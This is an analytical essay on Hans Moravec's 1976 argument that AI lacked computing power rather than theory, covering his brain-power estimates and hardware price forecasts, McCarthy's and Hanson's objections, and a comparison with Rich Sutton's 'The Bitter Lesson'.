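# Hans Moravec's "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" (1976) and the Bitter Lesson

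## What Moravec argued in 1976

Hans Moravec was a doctoral student at Stanford University when he wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay on artificial intelligence (AI) dated 12 May 1976. He argued that AI had made little progress mainly because its computers were about a million times too weak, and that falling prices could close the gap in ten years. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton made the related claim that, in the long run, general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

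Moravec became interested in computing power through his work on a robot. He worked at Stanford's AI laboratory from 1971 to 1980, with John McCarthy and Tom Binford as thesis advisers, according to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*. He wanted a wheeled cart to navigate by itself using a television camera. The laboratory's main computer, a KA-10 (a model of the PDP-10 mainframe), could not process pictures fast enough to steer the cart continuously. The cart moved in lurches that took up to 15 seconds each, as Moravec recalled in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980).

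The prevailing view was that AI lacked theory. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was not knowing how to write the programs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy thought existing machines were adequate and the field needed breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough. Moravec also dated his first write-up of the opposing case to 1974, two years before the essay.

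### Animals and aeroplanes

Moravec opens with zoology to argue that intelligence need not be very hard to build. He argues that intelligence evolved several times, so it is less likely to have depended on rare luck than a trait that evolved only once.

Moravec's most distant example is the octopus. Its last common ancestor with the vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, so its large brain and its eyes evolved separately from ours. He describes a film in which divers put a lobster in a fishbowl, cork the bowl and leave it near an octopus. The octopus repeatedly probes the bowl and retreats to its lair, then finally wraps its arms around the bowl and cork and pulls. Birds are closer relatives, but their line split from that of the mammals some 300 million years ago. On certain learning tests most birds outdo all mammals except the higher primates, and they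 rely on forebrain regions that mammals do not have. His other examples are whales, dolphins, elephants and apes. Some of this evidence is weak, because Moravec relies on films and anecdotes, and he admits that few people had run controlled experiments on cephalopods or whales. Birds are his best case, since he can cite both experiments and a different anatomy that does similar work.

Moravec argued that the cleverest animals all have large numbers of neurons. He associated near-human behaviour with about a hundred billion neurons, vision that forms images with a billion, the quick but stereotyped behaviour of a bee with a million, and the behaviour of a slug with a thousand. If different arrangements of nervous tissue can all produce intelligence, provided there is enough tissue, it makes sense to ask how much computing a machine would need before looking for the one correct theory of intelligence.

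Moravec argues that evolution produced workable designs without searching for the best ones, and that engineers can do the same, which makes the search much shorter. The number of ways to put parts together grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a design involves 30 yes-or-no choices, trying every combination takes about a billion trials. Settling the choices in three groups of ten and then joining the groups takes roughly three thousand trials, plus a little for overall planning. The resulting design will usually be bulkier and less efficient than the best one. Evolution worked this way from molecules to cells to organs, and Moravec thinks that human culture works in a similar way and far faster.

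Moravec (1977) went further in a later version of the text in *Intelligent Machines*, writing that a device too difficult for our technology to design should not be expected in nature either. This stronger claim has less support. Evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and the zoological evidence doesn't show that engineers can match its results with far fewer trials.

Moravec's second analogy is flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Moravec argues that people lacked engines with enough power for their weight. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled, but a strong enough engine can lift even a roof shingle. Engineers refined their understanding of lift and turbulence most effectively once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from. He concludes that "with enough power anything will fly".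 The analogy fits the order of events, in which crude success came before refinement. It is weaker as an account of what the early builders needed, because the Wright brothers also had to work out how to steer, a problem that a stronger engine would not have solved.

### What the extra power was for

Moravec uses "raw power" to mean the amount of computing a machine can do per second, whatever program it runs. The simplest way to use this power is brute force, which means solving a problem with a large amount of simple computation instead of a clever shortcut. For example, a brute force chess program works through huge numbers of possible move sequences, while a human master would consider a few.

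Moravec asserts that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that they were impractical only because the machines were too weak. He does not list them, but the clearest candidates elsewhere in the essay are searches through the possible moves of a game or steps of a proof, and simple operations applied across whole images. Much of his argument depends on this claim, which McCarthy called simply false in his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976).

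The rest of the argument would hold with a weaker version of this claim. Moravec says that researchers with weak machines had to spend time looking for methods that used less computation, even when nobody had evidence that such methods existed. He calls this honourable science but a slow way to get the job done. With more computing power, they could try competing methods and compare the results, and a failure would often lead them to a better one.

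Better tools would then speed up the work. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, can produce faster code if it has the computing time to search for improvements, and this saves human labour. Systems such as MACSYMA, which did algebra and calculus symbolically, could take on larger problems and so help with theory. Researchers could use each gain to improve the systems that had produced it. Moravec expected the intermediate programs to be ugly and inefficient. He thought the final ones would be as elegant as anything theorists could design, and would arrive sooner because machines had done more of the labour. He thought experimenting on powerful machines was the quickest way to find efficient methods, but programs that learn from data had no real part in his plan.

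### The estimate from vision

To estimate how much computing power machines lacked, Moravec needed a task that both brains and computers perform. He chose the early stages of vision, which biologists had studied in some detail in a few animals. His unit of work was one simple operation applied to every pixel of a million-pixel picture, such as subtracting the average brightness of each pixel's neighbourhood from that pixel to bring out edges.

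The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treats the image as having a million pixels. He takes the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, which gives a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, so the total is 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 whole-image operations a second.

The KA-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even when a programmer had written the code by hand in machine language. That picture is only a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a full-sized one would take 160 seconds. The computer's rate was therefore 1/160 of an operation per second, and the ratio is

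10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000.

Moravec then lowered his estimate for the visual system from 1.6 million KA-10s to 100,000, because a general-purpose computer can skip parts of a picture that do not matter. He allowed "an order of magnitude" for this advantage, but the reduction is a factor of 16, and he offers no calculation for it.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the whole cortex computes as intensively as the retina. Biologists had evidence for the first few layers, and Moravec extrapolated from these to a thousand. If only a tenth of those layers computed that intensively, the gap would shrink tenfold. The figure also depends on the computer's software and hardware. Moravec estimated that the same operations in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI, would require 10 to 100 times as many machines, while special-purpose hardware would require far fewer components.

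### The estimate from switching

Moravec's second estimate uses a more abstract measure of computing, which he took from information theory so that it would apply equally to a brain and a mainframe. He reasons that a rock does little computing because an observer can predict what it will do next, while a thing that computes a lot keeps changing state in ways that are hard to predict.

Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, where the i-th has probability p(i) and takes time t(i) to reach. Its "compute power" is

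CP = − Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) / t(i),

in bits per second. When all N states are equally likely and each takes the same time t, this reduces to log₂(N)/t. A device that settles unpredictably on one of two states a thousand times a second has a compute power of 1,000 bits per second, and a perfectly predictable device has none.

Moravec counts what the KA-10 could do in one microsecond. It could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast internal registers) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That gives 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 × 10⁶ bits per second. He calls this an extreme upper bound because many different sequences of instructions end in the same state. To correct for this, he supposes that the order of instructions never matters. All 1,000,000! orders of a million instructions then lead to one outcome, so he divides the number of outcomes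 by that factorial. In bits, this means subtracting log₂(1,000,000!), about 18.5 million, which leaves 8.5 × 10⁶ bits per second.

For the brain he makes four assumptions, and calls them "not unassailable":

- The processing happens in neurons and their connections, and not in some denser chemical code.
- The nervous system uses its neurons reasonably efficiently.
- A neuron is either firing or not firing, and can change about once a millisecond.
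- A human being has about 40 billion neurons.

Forty billion binary switches, each able to change a thousand times a second, give 40 × 10¹² bits per second. Moravec describes this as about a million times the maximum power of the KA-10, but his own figures give a ratio of about 4.7 million (40 × 10¹² ÷ 8.5 × 10⁶). His count of forty billion neurons is also lower than the hundred billion in his zoological section, which would raise the ratio to nearly 12 million.

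A more serious difficulty is that Moravec adjusts for redundancy only in the computer. He cuts its score by more than two thirds because its instructions are partly redundant, but he doesn't cut the brain's score, even though neurons that fire together or predictably are redundant in the same way. His measure also counts variety regardless of usefulness, so a good source of random noise could score as well as a brain of the same size.

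Moravec attributed most of the millionfold gap between computers and the brain to the way a general-purpose computer is organised. A processor with 100,000 devices that can each switch in 100 nanoseconds would have a potential of 10¹² bits per second if engineers could rewire it for every new task. That is only 40 times short of his figure for the brain. But rewiring takes design time, and he thought nobody could design such a machine within the next few years. Good high-level programming languages on far more powerful general-purpose hardware seemed to him a quicker route.

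He also checked whether physical limits were an obstacle. He estimated that an ordinary logic gate of the time was about a hundred times less energy-efficient than a neuron, and that the newest semiconductor gates matched it. The KA-10 as a whole was ten billion times less efficient than the brain, which again suggested that the gap came from organisation rather than components.

In the 1977 version, Moravec wrote that he had derived the factor of one million in two different ways, but the two estimates agree only loosely. The vision estimate covers one part of the nervous system and ranges from 100,000 to 1.6 million, while the switching estimate covers the whole nervous system and is nearly five million. Both are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. Even so, they would have to be very wrong for a KA-10 to have the raw power of a human brain. The largest scientific computers of the time,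 which Moravec put at about 100 times the speed of the KA-10, would also have fallen far short.

### The price of a million machines

Moravec calls the goal "human equivalence" and forecasts when people could afford hardware with that much power. His forecast does not include an estimate of how long the programming would take.

Moravec begins with a chart of transistor prices: $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960, 8 cents in 1965 and about a twentieth of a cent in a 1976 pocket calculator. He concludes that the price per electronic function had fallen by a factor of ten every five years. The endpoints support this, since the price fell by a factor of about 200,000 in 25 years and the rule predicts 100,000.

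Next he prices a small computer. An LSI-11 processor with a little memory sold for under $500 in bulk, and another $500 would buy more memory. So $1,000 would buy a machine somewhat less powerful than a KA-10, which had cost about half a million dollars when new. A million of these small machines, costing $1 billion at 1976 prices, should permit human equivalence.

Moravec expected prices to fall faster than the usual trend. He argued that when a device reaches a mass market, competition and volume can cut its price a hundredfold in five years, as had happened with transistor radios and was happening with calculators and digital watches. He expected microprocessors to follow as manufacturers put them into stoves, televisions and cars. He therefore predicted a hundredfold fall in the first five years and the usual tenfold fall in the next five, a thousandfold in all.

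| Year | Cost of a million small machines, Moravec's forecast | Cost at the usual trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1981 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1986 | $1 million | $10 million |

Moravec concluded that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power by about 1986, probably as a smaller number of faster processors. The usual trend would cut the price a hundredfold over the decade, and he expected a microprocessor boom to cut it by another factor of ten. Without the boom, the same power would have cost ten million dollars in 1986, or one million around 1991. His date therefore depended less on this optimistic assumption than on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the true requirement were a thousand times larger, the usual trend would take another fifteen years to reach it.

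When Moravec retold the story in 2004, he described an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars and producing a trillion operations per second. In the 1976 essay, he waits for prices to fall and mentions none of these details.

Moravec also proposed a way to link many separate computers into one powerful computer, extending a sorting network designed by the engineer K. E. Batcher. Every processor would send a message labelled with its destination and a priority. One network would sort the messages so that each processor received the most urgent one addressed to it, and a second would return acknowledgements to the senders. For about a thousand processors, he calculated that the system would need roughly four chips per processor and deliver messages in one or two microseconds.

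### Why the field had looked away

Moravec also tries to explain why so few of his colleagues talked about the shortage of computing power, which he considered obvious. In the early days of AI, he writes, many people suspected that their machines were much too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. When this did not happen, they stopped raising the subject. He blames wishful thinking, a sense that nothing could be done, and the fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

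Moravec also accuses many of the most influential people in AI of "scientific snobbery". He thought they wanted the field to resemble theoretical physics, where somebody discovers the laws of intelligence and building the machines becomes a detail. In his view, they looked down on the idea that AI was an engineering problem, to be solved by scale, steady improvement and an occasional insight. He asks where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. Moravec cites no evidence that his colleagues had these motives. The accusation also does little to answer a colleague who had considered the hardware and honestly judged that ideas were scarcer.

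Such a colleague could even have cited Moravec's own remark that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the field began, yet the results were embarrassingly sparse. Over twenty years that is a ten-thousandfold improvement, so the sparse results would be odd if power was the main thing missing. Moravec replies in the essay that the machines were still so far below the necessary level that the gains hardly counted. In 2004 he gave a better answer, that the computers AI researchers could actually use had stayed at about one million instructions per second for twenty years. If so, researchers had never been able to test what more power would do.

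## McCarthy's objections and Moravec's revised forecasts, 1976 to 2004

McCarthy responded to the essay within three weeks. A file in his directory on the Stanford computer, dated 29 May 1976, contains a page of short remarks titled *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*. McCarthy doubted the essay's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He also thought that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

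Both opinions follow from the belief that the field lacked ideas. With the right ones, a KA-10 might be enough, but no amount of power could make up for not having them. Nobody could test either opinion in 1976, because nobody had the program. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in power. This was a large concession, because Moravec's practical advice was to get much more powerful machines, and that advice is sound if the shortest path includes them, even if power alone would never be enough.

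Moravec had pointed out that all modern animals more than a few cells in size have nerve nets. McCarthy replied that this was no argument for building machines the same way, because evolution cannot reach every design open to an engineer. He added that he might have misunderstood and that Moravec was perhaps only comparing nerves with hormones. The essay does make that comparison, so McCarthy's objection probably does not apply. McCarthy also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms. If anything, this supports Moravec, because it means that the later steps went quickly.

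### The 44-hour photograph

McCarthy's sharpest objection was to Moravec's claim that brute force solutions to most AI problems were already known. If one existed for vision, McCarthy argued, Moravec could run it on a single photograph and show people the result. By Moravec's figures, processing one image on a KA-10 would take 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours, and McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours.

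The argument works because a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time and memory. A shortage of speed explains why a robot cannot see where it is going, but not why no program could interpret one photograph over a weekend. By Moravec's own estimate, skipping the uninteresting parts of a picture would have cut the KA-10's time to 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. A million-pixel picture would have nearly filled the machine's memory, but disks could have held the intermediate results.

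No direct answer from Moravec is known, but one can be reconstructed from his essay. It would be that somebody has to find the right program before anybody can run it, and that finding it takes many trial runs. In the 1977 version of the text, Moravec described having this problem with his own program for the cart, which needed several minutes per image. He could often judge a change only after tens of images, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a typical run would have taken days or weeks. The same passage is in Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a text he first dated 21 July 1976. He may have written it with McCarthy's comments in mind, but he does not mention them.

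Suppose each test of a full vision program uses thirty images. At 160,000 seconds per image on a KA-10, one test would take about 56 days, and a thousand tests would take about 150 years. On a KL-10, one test would take about 11 days and a thousand would take about 30 years. A computer that matched the visual system would finish each test in about three seconds.

This reply supports Moravec's advice to get more power, but it gives up the claim that McCarthy attacked, because researchers who need a thousand trial runs to find a program do not yet know the solution. Moravec nevertheless repeated the sentence about known brute force solutions, word for word, in 1977 and 1978. He conceded only a smaller point. In 1976 he had written that modern humans were probably not the most intelligent individual animals on the planet. McCarthy thought they probably were, and Moravec changed "probably" to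 "perhaps" in the later versions.

### What a million dollars bought in 1986

Moravec expected that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the power of a million small computers, which comes to roughly a trillion (10¹²) instructions per second.

Dongarra and Duff's *Advanced Architecture Computers* (1989) surveyed the fast machines on sale in the second half of the 1980s. A buyer with up to a million dollars could get a "minisupercomputer" such as the Alliant FX/8, which first shipped in 1985. Its theoretical peak was 94 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions) per second, and it reached 7.6 million on a standard test. These operations are not the same as instructions, but even at its peak the machine was about 10,000 times too slow. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers in the world in 1986, reached about 2 billion operations per second, which was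 still 500 times too slow. Most supercomputers cost between $5 million and $20 million.

The prices of ordinary computers give the same figure. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that a typical workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). At that price, a million dollars would have bought about 100 MIPS, whereas he had predicted a million MIPS.

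Moravec's largest mistake seems to have been the starting price. In 1976 he thought $1,000 would buy a machine nearly as fast as a KA-10, which he later rated at just under 1 MIPS. By his later figures, 1 MIPS did not fall to $1,000 until 1990. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1976 price was for bare processors and memory bought in bulk, while the 1990 price was for a complete workstation. But at the usual rate of a tenfold fall in price every five years, a fourteen-year delay corresponds to a factor of about 600, whereas the microprocessor boom he had hoped for would have contributed only a factor of ten.

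Moravec corrected much of this within two years. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he still wanted a million PDP-10s, but he now priced them as 10,000 of the largest scientific computers at $10 million each, for a total of $100 billion, "an offer easily refused". He left out the boom and expected prices to fall by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, so that a $10 million machine would be powerful enough by the start of the 21st century.

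He also said that when the right programs would exist was a separate and controversial question. He predicted "truly smart machines by 2010" by analogy with evolution. He counted about 300 million years from the first neuron to worms, the same from worms to simple vertebrates, and the same from there to humans. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected the next step thirty years later. This is weak evidence, because different milestones would give a different date.

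### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec argued that cheaper computing had not helped AI because researchers had not spent the savings on faster machines. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

Researchers' budgets per machine had fallen as fast as prices. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, listed what AI groups could pay for a computer:

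- about $10 million in the mid-1960s, when military money was plentiful after Sputnik
- $1 million in the 1970s
- $100,000 in the early 1980s
- $10,000 in the late 1980s

The number of machines grew, and more researchers had one to themselves, but each machine was about as fast as the one it replaced. Moravec (2000) pointed out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that weapons laboratories, by contrast, kept buying new supercomputers. By 1990 a 1-MIPS personal computer cost $1,000, and there was little reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, as prices fell, researchers bought faster machines instead of cheaper ones. Moravec estimated that the typical AI machine ran at 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. In those years programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robots drove across country.

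In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether the pace of AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer anyone in AI could use. In the first case, Hanson argued, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. In the second, Moravec needed to show how fast the best computer had been. Hanson believed that some groups had used Connection Machines, which linked thousands of small processors, before 1990.

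Moravec replied that those machines had been little help. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He said that AI had no better computers mainly because it lacked money, and to a lesser extent because McCarthy and others believed, and taught generations of students, that the field did not need them.

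Moravec also worked through Hanson's proposal in a simple model. A thousand researchers have 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Each researcher has that much power in year 20. If only ten researchers remain, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, they have it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. His answer is sensible, but it means that progress also depends on how many people are trying things. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a rule for how the number of successful trials depends on people and machines. If extra workers were always equally productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

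### From the retina to the brain

In 1988 Moravec, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, published the book *Mind Children*, with a new estimate of the brain's computing power. He started from vision again, this time using only the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

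1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec then multiplied by 10,000 to get 10¹³ for the whole brain. In his 2004 retrospect he wrote that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but his published counts do not give that multiplier. In 1998 he put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would give only 10¹² for the brain. Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) may explain the difference. He said there that *Mind Children* had given a range and that his newer figure was at the top of it, so the 10¹³ was probably a value from the middle.

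The newer figure was 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS. Moravec reached it by scaling up from the same retina by volume, since the brain is about 100,000 times as large. He argued that a large neuron with thousands of connections can do the work of many small ones, and that a given volume of tissue takes the same resources to grow and feed however it is divided into cells. Evolution should therefore favour the most computation per cubic centimetre. He admitted that his figure could be too high, because the retina has to be thin and transparent and so might be unusually dense. It could also be too low if the rest of the brain, without that restriction, had evolved better designs.

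Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, thought the retina was too specialised to stand for the brain. He preferred to scale up by counting neurons, which multiplies the figure for the retina by only 1,000 to 10,000. He said this made Moravec's estimate too small by a factor of 10 to 100, but it actually makes the estimate too large by that factor. Sandberg's other estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10¹⁶. Reasonable methods gave answers from 10¹² to 10¹⁶, a difference that would take twenty years to cover at the usual rate of falling computer prices.

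Moravec used chess as an independent check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The IBM computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its computing power for chess alone was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so Moravec could have explained a different result just as easily by assuming a different fraction.

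### Hardware or intelligence?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if the past rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Some later readers take the book to forecast human-level AI by 2028, because it refers to human equivalence in forty years, while others think it forecasts only the hardware.

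Moravec's forecasts that gave both dates and prices were about hardware. He expected intelligence to follow, and described robots half a century away that would reason better than people and see and move about as well as people do, but this forecast, for about 2038, was looser. He also distinguished the two in 1998, when Robot Books suggested to him that human-level robots were always forty years away. He answered that the date for sufficient computing power had moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025, but he still allowed another forty years for the robots themselves, or less than thirty if "vigorous young developers" took over.

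| Forecast made in | Power required (instructions per second) | Price | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10¹² (a million small machines) | $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1978 | 10¹² (a million PDP-10s) | $10 million | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2004 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | about 2030 |

In both 1998 and 2004, Moravec gave the budget in *Mind Children* as $10,000, but the book's forecast for 2030 gives $1,000.

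Between the first row and the last, the date slips by 44 years. The usual trend in prices makes it possible to divide this up:

- Without the microprocessor boom, the 1976 forecast moves from 1986 to 1991.
- With the starting price corrected by fourteen years, it moves to 2005.
- With a target a hundred times higher, it moves to 2015.
- With a budget of $1,000 instead of $1 million, it moves to 2030.

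The smaller budget therefore accounts for fifteen years, the higher target for ten, and mistakes about prices for the other nineteen. The budget shrank partly because Moravec was asking a different question. In 1976 he asked when a laboratory could afford one machine, but by 1998 he was asking when such machines would make economic sense, and he saw no point in tying up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Somebody willing to pay more could have the hardware much sooner. In 2004 Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had just built a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million.

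### Power and knowledge

Forecasts of when hardware will arrive matter for AI only if ability follows computing power. In 1998 Moravec argued that it does, because chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved as their machines got faster. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected processor speed to limit progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world. If they were right, faster processors might not speed up progress on those problems, and success at chess doesn't show that they would.

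Moravec replied that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He said that most human intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson pointed out that this did not answer the question, since faster machines might not speed up the collection of all that knowledge. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power. He still thought that computing power determined the rate of progress under current conditions, and he expected larger systems to need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

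Moravec had a better answer in the paper itself, though he did not use it against Hanson. He observed that the best programs on 1-MIPS machines were carefully written by hand, while those on 100-MIPS machines had so many adjustable settings that learning programs set them better than people could. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they learned unusual typefaces from examples. The speech recogniser Sphinx II, which a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec expected large computers to do the training and robots with much smaller processors to run copies of the result. If programs can acquire knowledge from examples, more computing power also helps with Hanson's knowledge-limited problems,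 provided somebody can supply the examples.

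## Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" compared with Moravec's essay

Rich Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay dated 13 March 2019, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

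### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, one of the few ways to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. Adding this knowledge always helps at first, and researchers enjoy doing it. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and a program full of human knowledge makes poor use of it. Its progress levels off, and a method that gets better results from extra computation overtakes it.

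Sutton thinks that two kinds of method, search and learning, can keep improving with more computation, however much there is. Search means generating and comparing many possibilities, and learning means improving a program's behaviour from data or experience. He had defined the idea more exactly in a 2016 talk where, according to Synced's *Richard Sutton* (2017), he called a method scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the computation it gets.

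Falling prices alone do not establish Sutton's conclusion. Suppose a piece of human knowledge makes a program ten times as efficient. Computing takes about five years to become ten times cheaper, so the program starts about five years ahead of one without the knowledge. But it can also run on the cheaper computers and keep the same advantage. It loses its lead only if the knowledge hinders further improvement. Sutton argues that it usually does, because it complicates the program, takes up researchers' time and makes them attached to their approach. He grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other" but claims that in practice they do, which only the historical record can support.

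### Chess and the other cases

A chess program generates moves, replies and replies to those replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Programmers can improve it by making it search more positions or by building in more chess knowledge to evaluate them. Sutton writes that most computer-chess researchers preferred to work on knowledge and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a massive search on special hardware. They objected that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and not how people played.

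Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge, as the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen pointed out in his notes on the essay. At its peak it examined about 200 million positions a second, but it scored them using some 8,000 features, many of which came from experts. One feature gave a rook with a pawn in front of it about half the credit for an open line if the pawn might be able to clear the line by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

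Deep Blue therefore shows that search was necessary, but not that chess knowledge hindered progress. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, is better evidence for Sutton's argument. It started with only the rules, learned to score positions by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, a leading program whose scoring rules people had written. Nielsen guesses that the same method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, for lack of computing power. If so, the lesson would have been bad advice for anyone who had to win that year. Nielsen complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

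Computer Go followed a similar course twenty years later. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from about 2015, Sutton extended the trend of the best search programs and projected a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined search with learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Learning probably accounts for much of the gap between the projection and the result, although DeepMind also had more hardware than earlier teams.

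Sutton's speech recognition example starts with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that needed more computation, and this approach won out. Neural networks later did better still with even less human knowledge.

Sutton's last case is vision, where early programs looked for edges or for "generalized cylinders", a way of describing solid shapes. Modern neural networks learn what to look for. The case applies directly to Moravec, who had counted edge detection among the basic operations in his estimate of the brain's power. However, people still design part of a vision network. For example, many networks use convolution, which applies the same small learned filter all over the image, because researchers know that an object can appear anywhere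 in a picture. Sutton mentions convolution himself, so he can only be claiming that less built-in knowledge works better, not that having none works best.

### Where the two essays agree

Moravec and Sutton rely on the same trend and the same rate. Sutton's slides show computer power per $1,000 doubling every 18 months, which works out to Moravec's factor of ten every five years.

Both essays therefore face the same objection, that the trend may not last. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen also expected a slowdown, but thought specialised chips and other improvements might still make computing a million times cheaper over the next few decades.

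Moravec and Sutton both blame the field's resistance on researchers' tastes. Moravec thought his colleagues wanted to find the laws of intelligence, as physicists find laws of nature, while Sutton thought his colleagues wanted programs that worked the way they believed their own minds worked. Both explanations are plausible, but each rests mainly on its author's experience of his colleagues.

Moravec and Sutton also prefer trying things out to working out a theory in advance. Moravec wrote that AI needed "a stronger experimental base", like physics, aeronautics and meteorology. He expected people to do the experimenting by writing competing programs and comparing the results, whereas Sutton wants the program itself to do it. Sutton writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us".

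### Where they differ

Moravec came close to Sutton's idea. He described evolution and human culture as the same process of trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes. He compared the possible ways of wiring a brain, which evolution had searched, with the set of all possible programs, which anyone trying to create intelligence in a computer can search. But he did not propose a general method for the computer to search that set itself.

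Moravec's plans for software left much of the design to people. He sketched a version of Lisp in which different processors would evaluate parts of an expression at the same time, and a version of Algol in which programmers would mark the statements that could run together. He imagined one group of processors handling the early stages of vision, another using geometry to interpret the image, and a third reasoning about the scene in Lisp. People would have had to choose these stages and write the programs for them. Sutton advises against this kind of design and lists simple ways of thinking about space and objects among the things researchers should not build in.

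Moravec also says how much computing power human intelligence needs and when people will be able to afford it. *The Bitter Lesson* gives neither an amount nor a date, because Sutton is advising researchers on which methods to study. Moravec's predictions are therefore easier to refute, and his date of 1986 was wrong. It is harder to say what would refute Sutton, since a defender can always reply that there is not enough computation yet.

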